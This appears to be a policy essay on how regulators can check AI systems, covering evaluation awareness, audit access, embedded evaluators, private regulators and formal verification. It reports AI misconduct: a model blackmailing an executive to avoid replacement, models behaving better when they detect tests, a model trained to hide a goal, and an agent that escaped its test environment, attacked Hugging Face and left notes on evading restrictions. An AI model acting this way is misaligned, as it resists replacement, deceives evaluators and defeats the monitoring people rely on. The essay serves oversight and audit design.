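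Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it had written that the situation seemed real, and in 7% of those in which it had written that the situation seemed to be a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that recognising the test caused the restraint. Apollo Research reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its joint work with OpenAI also found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

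Running more trials does not correct the error that arises when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of ordinary conversations, but recognises 90% of test prompts and answers those safely. A regulator would measure a failure rate of 0.1%. With 3,000 prompts it would see about three failures instead of 30, and with 300,000 prompts it would get the same wrong rate with a much narrower margin of error.

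### Four kinds of access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Black-box access is less risky than handing over the weights, and the same test works on any type of model. The paper also describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", which is too strong for a model that can recognise an audit, since it could behave differently during one.

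Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare black-box access with three other kinds:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Measuring behaviour |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | Seeing how close the model came to a different answer |
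| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Examining the computation, and searching for failures more efficiently |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, internal test results and details of use | Checking how the developer worked, and choosing better tests |

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to report what access they had. A finding of no dangerous behaviour means much less from an auditor who sent a few thousand prompts than from one who also read the training records.

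### Why a clean test record cannot support an absence claim

An absence claim is a statement that a system lacks some property, such as a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot support such claims. A model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model that never had one.

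The value of a clean test result depends on how often the test would expose a model with a hidden objective. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has one. If the test would expose half of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it would expose only one in ten, the chance falls to about 0.9%, and if it would expose none, the chance stays at 1%. Tests can therefore provide some evidence that a model has no hidden objective, but nobody currently knows how often they would expose one in a leading model.

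Seth and Sankarapu apply the argument to only some of what a law might require. They accept that tests are enough to measure bias or robustness within stated limits, or to show that a model has an ability. A failed attempt to show an ability, however, might mean only that the tester prompted the model poorly or that the model performed below its ability.

They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a law's evidence presumes and the access that independent checkers can get. They rated 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and found none for which checkers could verify every kind of claim. Their ratings were:

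- **green** if checkers already have the access they need
- **amber** if they could get it under special arrangements, as with the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models
- **red** if they would need access that nobody yet provides at scale, as with California's SB 53.

Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, did best because it mostly confines itself to properties that outsiders can test.

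Seth and Sankarapu's rating of SB 53 is debatable. By their definition, the gap should be small, because the law accepts published documents and the developer's own tests, and checkers can get that kind of access. They rate it red because they think the law's required risk assessments rest on the assumption that there are no hidden objectives, which these documents cannot establish. That is more a mismatch between claims and evidence than between two levels of access. They also wrongly describe the law as lacking civil penalties, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary text.

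The estimate of checkers' access is based on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025. Access has improved since then. For example, the Commission can now request a model's weights for an Article 92 evaluation. Checkers who receive the weights still need a reliable way to interpret them.

### Three kinds of evidence from inside a model

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which developers would support specific safety claims with internal evidence. Their example is a model that reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. Besides the usual refusal rate, the developer would supply:

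1. **A probe.** A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each of a model's activations by a fixed number and adds the results. Researchers choose the numbers so that the total is high for prompts of one kind, here dangerous requests, and low for others. They then try the probe on prompts they did not use to build it.
2. **An intervention.** Researchers replace the activations in one part of the model with those from a different prompt, or switch that part off. If the model then refuses less often, that part contributes to the refusals.
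3. **A comparison before and after training.** Researchers look for the same internal pattern in the model as it was before safety training. If the pattern appeared only afterwards, the training probably produced it.

A probe alone might detect only that a prompt mentions a disease, without showing that the model uses this information to decide whether to refuse. The intervention tests whether the model uses it, and the comparison tests whether it came from the safety training.

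An independent body would set minimum thresholds before the evaluation. The probe would have to score a random positive example higher than a random negative one at least 95% of the time. The intervention would have to change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, while any increase would be enough for the comparison. A checker would rerun the analyses in secure hardware within a fixed computing limit, such as one day on a single H100 chip, and publish the outcome even if the results did not hold up.

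The last two thresholds seem low. Suppose a model refuses 96% of dangerous requests on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs. If switching off one part of the model lowered the rate to 93%, the result would meet the threshold, even though the model would still refuse nearly all dangerous requests. A regulator would learn more from a threshold based on how much of the refusal behaviour disappears.

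The trial also would not directly test claims that a model lacks something. Seth and Sankarapu require that a checker be able to determine whether each claim holds on a set of new examples. A checker could do this for "the model refuses these requests", but not for "the model has no hidden objective", because nobody can supply examples of an objective they have not thought of.

Probes have nevertheless revealed things that outputs did not show. Yin and colleagues (2025) used them on reasoning models and found that a strong internal signal for refusing a harmful request fell sharply just before the model answered. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive answers, and the probes caught 95% to 99% of them at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

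That performance is good enough to help an investigator but not to prove that a model was deceptive. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly 99% of the answers it flagged would be honest.

Seth and Sankarapu think checkers could already apply probes and some interventions to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They think current secure hardware can't handle full interventions on models above about 400 billion parameters. The comparison also requires a copy of the model from before safety training, which developers may be reluctant to share.

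### A blind audit of a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, describes a test of whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing invented research about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It began to exploit others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to admit that it had this objective.

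Four teams who did not know the objective had up to three days to investigate the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. Their methods included searches of the training data, conversations with the model, and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into parts that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not find the objective.

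The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment does not show which of the two made the difference. Seth and Sankarapu cite it as evidence for interpretability tools, but a regulator can more safely conclude that auditors should ask for both the weights and the data.

Four teams are also too few to show how reliable such audits are. If an audit with full access finds a planted objective with probability *p*, three teams all succeed with probability *p*³. This is above 5% for any *p* above 0.37, so three successes are compatible with audits that miss most hidden objectives. To support a claim that a model has no hidden objective, auditors would need a detection rate from many such trials, with objectives as hard to find as the ones regulators worry about. An objective that arose by accident might be harder to find than a planted one, because it might leave no revealing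 documents in the training data.

### When an internal explanation misleads

Interpretability methods are still immature, partly because a single unit in a network can respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025 after the autoencoders performed worse than simple probes on practical tasks. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the methods are immature, which is one reason they want a voluntary trial instead of a legal requirement.

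Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously the objection that internal evidence could create a new kind of false confidence. A probe might work every time a checker reruns it and still misidentify what the model is doing, and officials may trust a diagram of "the safety circuit" more than they should. They reply that agreement between three different kinds of evidence is harder to get by accident. This helps only if the three can fail separately. If all of them rely on the same unrepresentative prompts, they could agree and still be wrong. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu would have lawmakers require narrower claims from developers.

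*The Open-Box Fallacy* rejects the idea that officials should wait for an internal explanation before authorising a system. Its example is a surgeon, whom hospitals allow to operate because of exams, supervised practice and monitored results, without any theory of how the surgeon's brain makes decisions. The paper would authorise each use of an AI system separately, subject to six conditions:

- The authorisation covers a defined use.
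- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- Someone monitors the results after release.
- A named organisation is responsible.
- The people affected can appeal.
- Officials can withdraw permission.

A use must pass all six to get authorisation. The paper cites a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that the documents for only 62 included plans for a prospective study after release.

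The paper also cites a clinical experiment by Basu and colleagues (2026) to show that understanding a model is not the same as controlling it. Information about hazards was detectable in the model's activations 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it in its answers. This gap is a good argument against relying on probes to correct a model, but it also gives an auditor a reason to examine the activations, since they contained information that the answers did not.

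The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *The Open-Box Fallacy* concedes that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct evidence about deceptive objectives, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that behavioural tests suffice for many other properties. A regulator assessing a CV-sorting tool should therefore spend its money on representative tests and monitoring. Internal evidence is worth its cost mainly for powerful models, where hidden objectives could do the most damage and monitoring might detect them too late.

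### Incidents that outsiders learned of late

Some risks arise before a developer has a finished model to test. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General and 14 counterparts wrote a letter, relying on press reports, about an OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted several days and involved more than 17,000 actions. According to the letter, OpenAI established that its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the attack and told the FBI.

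The letter also lists earlier warning signs that the public learned of only through the press. One agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal restrictions. In other tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. Some employees struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous evaluations.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour and does embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument fits the facts in the letter. The failures were in a test environment and in the company's monitoring, and a tester who sends prompts to a released product cannot see either. An evaluator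 inside the company could have asked which agents the monitors covered and looked for gaps in their records.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, recommends that assessments start with three subjects: how a company monitors the agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models follow their developers' intentions. It also recommends that evaluators be present continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

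### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic used to give outside reviewers much less access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of the company's August 2026 risk report by reading the internal version, without examining the evidence behind it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

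Even a review of documents can show that the evidence for a claim is thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an earlier risk report, points out that Anthropic had relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees to conclude that one model could not replace the company's junior researchers. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be informative.

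In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information but can no longer veto what they publish.

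In November, METR published a first result on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

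For METR, this was verification, because its staff saw evidence that could have contradicted the company. Readers of the published version have to take METR's word for much of it, but that is still better than taking Anthropic's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A regulator with the power to demand documents could ask for the unredacted report, so that officials could see the evidence while the company's secrets stayed protected from competitors.

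OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at the company for four months, to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within that run.
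- **Transluce**, a research nonprofit, has six weeks on site to review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will examine the insides of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors and questions. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than an outside check.

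The rules on what evaluators may publish differ:

| Arrangement | What the company can do | What the evaluators can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | That the company redacted nothing |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Redact non-public information | That redactions exist, and whether findings depend on them |
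| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limit the conclusions, and which questions they could not assess |

Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from careless remarks, but also gives it some control over what may be the best source of information about monitoring failures.

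Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. That reasoning does not justify delaying a finding that a company ignored its own safety rules. A fair arrangement would set a maximum delay and let evaluators tell a regulator immediately.

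Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be an effective check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

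The objection that a company can revoke access is hard to answer while that access is voluntary. METR's findings still have some value, since a company that expelled its evaluators would attract suspicion. But the arrangement is weakest during a serious dispute between the company and its evaluators, when a regulator would need it most.

### Licensed private regulators, and who pays them

A law could make outside checks compulsory without the government hiring all the experts. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company above some threshold would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would write detailed rules and check compliance. The government would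 audit these regulators and could withdraw their licences.

SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary scheme in which the state would designate private bodies to certify AI systems. A company with a certificate would get a legal defence if someone sued it over an injury. This rewards companies that join, but it also makes a certificate valuable even if the checks behind it were weak. If a private body certifies a dangerous system by mistake, anyone the system injures may find it harder to win compensation.

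| | Regulatory markets | SB 813 as introduced | Embedded evaluators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who authorises the checker? | The government | The state | The company |
| What does the company gain? | Permission to operate | A defence in lawsuits | Public trust |
| Who can remove the checker? | The government | The state | The company |

Both proposals for private regulators would let a company choose its regulator. Competition could encourage regulators to find cheaper and better tests, but also to be lenient, because a strict regulator would lose customers. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this leniency, so officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit. New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests that officials may not have that expertise.

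An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much the method of payment matters. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

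Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the payment alone may not explain the improvement.

AI regulators could copy this by choosing the auditors themselves and paying them from a fee charged to developers. They could also repeat some of the auditors' work, although remeasuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than repeating a four-month investigation inside a company. Random assignment works well when there are dozens of competent firms, but only a handful of organisations can currently examine a leading AI model, and several of them already work with the companies they would have to judge.

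## Proving properties of the design

Tests and audits cover only the cases examined. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or model meets a precisely stated requirement on every input in a stated range. A regulator with a valid proof doesn't need to estimate how often the system violates the requirement within that range, because it never does. But engineers cannot yet produce such proofs for the largest AI models, and a proof is only as useful as the requirement it covers.

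### A proof about two units of a network

In many neural networks, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The usual notation for this is max(0, *x*). A tiny network with two inputs and two such units might compute:

*y* = max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b*)

Suppose *a* and *b* can each take any value from 0 to 1, and the developer claims that *y* never exceeds 1.6. The simplest way to look for a proof is to work out the highest possible value at each step:

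1. *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, so max(0, *a* − *b*) is at most 1.
2. *b* lies between 0 and 1, so max(0, *b*) is at most 1.
3. *y* is therefore at most 1 + 1 = 2.

This bound is sound, meaning no permitted input can push *y* above it, but it is loose. The first term reaches 1 only if *b* is 0, and the second only if *b* is 1, so *y* never reaches 2. Since the bound of 2 is more than 1.6, it does not prove the developer's claim.

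Splitting the range of *b* in half gives a better bound. If *b* is between 0 and 0.5, the two terms are at most 1 and 0.5. If *b* is between 0.5 and 1, they are at most 0.5 and 1. The total is at most 1.5 either way, which proves the claim. With four pieces the bound falls to 1.25, and with 100 pieces to 1.01.

The true maximum is 1. When *a* is larger than *b*, the two *b*s cancel and *y* equals *a*. Otherwise the first term is zero and *y* equals *b*. A claim that *y* never exceeds 1.2 is therefore true, but the proof with two halves could not establish it. A regulator should not treat a failed proof as evidence that a claim is false.

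Random tests can err in the opposite direction. If the developer had claimed that *y* never exceeds 0.9999, the claim would be false, because *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives *y* = 1. Yet 3,000 random tests would find no violation about 55% of the time.

Splitting soon takes a lot of computation. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce 2<sup>3072</sup> pieces. Software can instead split on whether each unit outputs zero, which gives the exact maximum in the example after two cases. But a network with 300 units can have up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

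Better bounds reduce the need to split. When *a* − *b* is between −1 and 1, max(0, *a* − *b*) is never above the line 0.5 × (*a* − *b*) + 0.5. Replacing the first term with this line cancels part of *b* and gives *y* ≤ 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* + 0.5. The right-hand side is at most 1.5, which is the same bound that splitting gave.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare their proof tools in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven took part in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with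 splitting. Claude wrote most of the second-place tool over two months.

The smallest networks had about 100 parameters and the largest had 138 million. Some examples are:

| Network | Parameters | Requirement to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone stays stable |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice stays within set limits for given positions and speeds |
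| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A small picture keeps its label if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Power grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | The planned settings come close to respecting the grid's physical limits |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | A picture keeps its label after changes to between one and all of its pixels |

The organisers set problems with networks of these sizes, but the tools did not necessarily solve every problem. The vision transformers are the most similar to today's language models, and their designers had to cut them down to two or three layers so that the tools might be able to solve the problems. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, is about five million times larger than these transformers.

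The requirements are also modest. Each proof covers only slight changes to one picture, so a developer who completed proofs for 200 pictures would still have no guarantee for any other. A stable label can still be wrong, and the two vision transformers correctly label only about 60% of unaltered pictures.

Rounding causes a further difficulty, because many tools calculate with exact arithmetic, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. In 2026 the organisers therefore reran every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and did not count it as a refutation if the outputs broke the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still change with the details of the computation. A regulator should ask by what margin a requirement holds, because one proved with almost no margin might not hold on another chip.

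A regulator should also ask what "proved" means for a given tool. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for the worst outputs and reports a requirement as satisfied if it finds none that violate it. Its developers describe these results as high-confidence but unsound, so such a result is closer to a thorough test than to a proof.

### A fixed limit around the model

Developers can often prove more about the ordinary software around a model than about the model itself. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices and states in its documentation that the agent cannot pay more than €10,000 at once. Nobody could prove this from the weights of a large language model. But the company can route each of the agent's payment requests through a short program that rejects anything above €10,000 and passes the rest to the bank.

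An inspector can read this program in a few minutes, and a proof can cover every possible amount. The limit holds whatever the model outputs, even if an attacker has tricked it or it has a hidden objective. For large payments, the company therefore does not have to prove that the model has no hidden objective.

This depends on every payment passing through the program. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a paper from the company AlphaBitCore, proposes a design to ensure that. The AI plans an action, a gateway allows or refuses it, a separate component carries it out, and another records it. Only the component that carries out actions has the passwords needed to change anything. In a prototype on a single machine, the checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task and 4.4% to the running time of a larger workload.

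Rhodes and Kang prove that anyone who defeats the scheme must have forged a signature, broken the cryptography or exploited a fault in how the company set it up. A setup fault is the most likely of these in practice. A regulator should therefore ask for a list of every account, password and network connection through which the agent could move money, because even with a perfect proof, one bank password in a shared folder could let the agent bypass the scheme. OpenAI had described its test environment as isolated before an agent got out of it and attacked Hugging Face.

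The rule can also be too narrow. An agent could stay within it by sending fifty payments of €9,999, so the company needs to limit the daily total as well. The program has to check which currency each amount is in. It would allow a €500 payment to a fraudster unless it checked the recipient against an approved list, which somebody has to keep accurate.

Engineers in other fields use the same approach. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites Bloomfield and Rushby, who recommend that when engineers have only weak evidence about a learned component, a simpler and well-proven guard should check it as it runs. This suits payments, medicine doses and vehicle speeds, where a program can recognise a dangerous action from a number. It suits chatbots much less because their dangerous output is text, and a program that could recognise every dangerous paragraph would probably have to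 be an AI model too, with the same verification problems.

### Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries

The software around a model usually relies on libraries, which are shared components that do jobs such as unpacking files or reading images. A bug in one of these could let an attacker get around a limit. Proving properties of all this code used to take too much work for most projects. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years.

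In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

The method starts from fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how it turns each test into a theorem:

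1. Ordinary software tools combine the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, an open chip design. They add checks that turn hidden memory errors into visible crashes.
2. Another program combines this with mathematical descriptions of the chip and of Linux, and generates the statement that the test never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof of the statement.
4. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects it.
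5. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, and the process starts again with the repaired version.

One of these proofs shows that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, a particular test program finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The proof assumes that the program runs as a single thread, that the descriptions of the chip and of Linux are accurate, and that Rocq has no bug that affects the proof.

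A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, and all the proofs together total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Rocq checks them, so nobody has to read them. This makes them attractive evidence for a regulator, which can rerun the checker without trusting the developer or the AI that wrote the proof, and spend its time reviewing the much shorter statement and assumptions.

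Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes and that random testing would probably miss. A proof about a repaired library does not apply to the unrepaired version, so a regulator also has to check which version a product contains.

The proofs do not establish that the libraries are free of bugs. Lim and colleagues show why with a small example that lets a program open a block of data, read from it and close it. The fuzz test opens the block, reads once and closes it, and the proof that this never crashes is correct. But suppose another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block. The second read should stop after the remaining 24 bytes. Because of a bug, it continues 16 bytes past the end, where there may be somebody else's data.

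Their remedy is a different kind of test program, whose input can represent any permitted sequence of calls to the library. A proof about this program would cover everyone who uses the library as intended. They have published such programs for 29 libraries, mostly as a challenge to others, because proofs about arbitrarily long sequences are harder.

Errors can also lie outside a proof. The blog kirancodes.me describes a compression program that came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file of less than 1 GB always returns the original. A Claude agent then ran it 105 million times on test inputs. According to the result quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the program itself had no memory errors, and both bugs the agent found "sat outside the boundary of what the proofs cover". One was in the supporting software that programs written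 in the same language need in order to run.

So choosing what to prove is increasingly the difficult part. Lim and colleagues conclude this, as do Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, in *The proof is in the spec*. None of the proofs for the 123 libraries is about how an AI model behaves.

### What aviation asks of software, and of AI

Aviation has some of the strictest software rules of any industry. The standard DO-178C sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. At Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, engineers must link every system requirement to more detailed requirements, then to source code and to tests. They must also link every piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* points out that code with no matching requirement counts against the applicant even if it works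 correctly.

Tests at Level A must also exercise every decision in the code. For example, if a program sounds an alarm when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome. The standard relies mostly on such tests and on independent review, but a supplement, DO-333, lets engineers use formal proofs in place of some tests.

These rules reveal little about a neural network. Its code consists largely of a few routines that multiply and add, and almost any input runs all of them, so a single test can appear to cover the whole program. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no requirement explains why one weight is 0.37 rather than 0.36, so by the logic of DO-178C the weights would be code that no requirement justifies.

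The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore been developing separate rules. In a 2024 concept paper, it distinguished AI that assists a person from AI that works with a person as a team, and set out a process for checking how developers train a model. Its formal proposal in 2025, NPA 2025-07, contains guidance on trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of complying. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the agency was moving on to requirements for particular areas of aviation.

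Industry bodies are meanwhile writing a technical standard for learned components, ED-324. They aimed to finish it in December 2026, and it was still a draft when Tan wrote about it that autumn. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* describes three changes from DO-178C:

- Engineers define the full range of conditions in which the system will operate, instead of a complete set of requirements for its software.
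- They trace the model back to its training data, instead of tracing code back to requirements.
- They show that its error rate stays within statistical bounds, instead of showing that it always gives the specified output.

The aviation industry, which has decades of experience with strict certification, is preparing to accept statistical evidence for learned components. This is safer in aviation than it would be for a chatbot, because an airport runway in daylight presents a far narrower range of inputs than the text people might type, and a pilot or another system can often catch a mistake.

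### The case for provably safe AI, and its critics

Some researchers want much stronger guarantees for powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers build systems from three parts:

1. **A world model**, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
2. **A safety specification**, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
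3. **A verifier**, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a probability, such as less than one chance in a million of an unacceptable effect. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests are not enough where a single failure could be catastrophic, since a powerful system may face situations or choose actions that no tester thought of. They also expect AI to do much of the work of building the models and proofs. People would not have to trust that AI, because a simple checker can confirm a proof regardless of what produced it.

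The power grid problems in the 2026 competition are a small example of the approach. A neural network calculates how much electricity each generator should produce. The world model consists of the physical equations for the grid, and the specification limits the balance of power, the load on each line, the output of each generator and the voltage. Even in this small example, the designers admit that the variations in demand they use do not exactly match physical laws.

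Andrew Dickson, in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof is about symbols and holds for the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. Nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, and making one would take an enormous number of measurements. Dickson also doubts that people could rely on a proof about a physical device without repeatedly inspecting it, since somebody might have altered it.

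Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete if it is cautious and includes every outcome that can't be ruled out, as the interval bounds did in the example with two units. But cautious bounds are loose. With a model of the human body that allowed for everything biologists don't understand, we could approve almost no medicines, even safe ones.

Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries show that AI can write very long proofs cheaply and that people can check them without trusting the AI. This supports one part of the proposal but leaves the other parts untested. Theorem could describe the "world" of those programs accurately, down to each instruction of the chip, because engineers designed it. The case for guaranteed safety is therefore good for software, chips and perhaps power grids, but weak for a general assistant that advises people about their health, money and relationships.

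### When a proof covers the wrong requirement

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to write the safety specification, and the most important terms in AI laws have no agreed formal definition. Tan separates two ways a proof can go wrong. The checker may be unsound and accept a false proof, or it may be sound while the formal statement fails to capture what the original requirement meant. Better proof tools help only with the first problem.

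Fairness is a good test, because researchers have proposed many formal definitions of it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. A CV-sorting tool that made no mistakes would select 50% of the men and 30% of the women, giving an impact ratio of 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to select 100 unqualified women or reject 125 qualified men. An engineer could prove that a tool selects exactly the qualified applicants, or that its impact ratio is at least 0.8, but no tool can do both for these applicants.

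Another definition requires that changing an applicant's sex, and nothing else, never changes the score. Engineers could prove this for a small model that uses a table of applicants' details. Any tool that does not receive the applicant's sex meets the definition automatically. But a tool that meets it could still disadvantage women by responding to other details associated with sex. Amazon's CV-screening tool reportedly marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a sports club.

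Honesty is harder to define. A rule could require a model's answers to match its beliefs, but there is no agreed way to identify those beliefs from its activations. Software can easily enforce a narrower rule, such as showing a quotation only if the same words appear in the source document. This would stop invented quotations, though an answer could still mislead readers by quoting selectively.

Tests also need a definition of failure, but a tester can ask three doctors whether a particular answer was dangerous and count their disagreements. A proof needs a definition that a machine can apply in advance to every possible answer. So regulators can measure some harms that nobody can yet rule out by proof.

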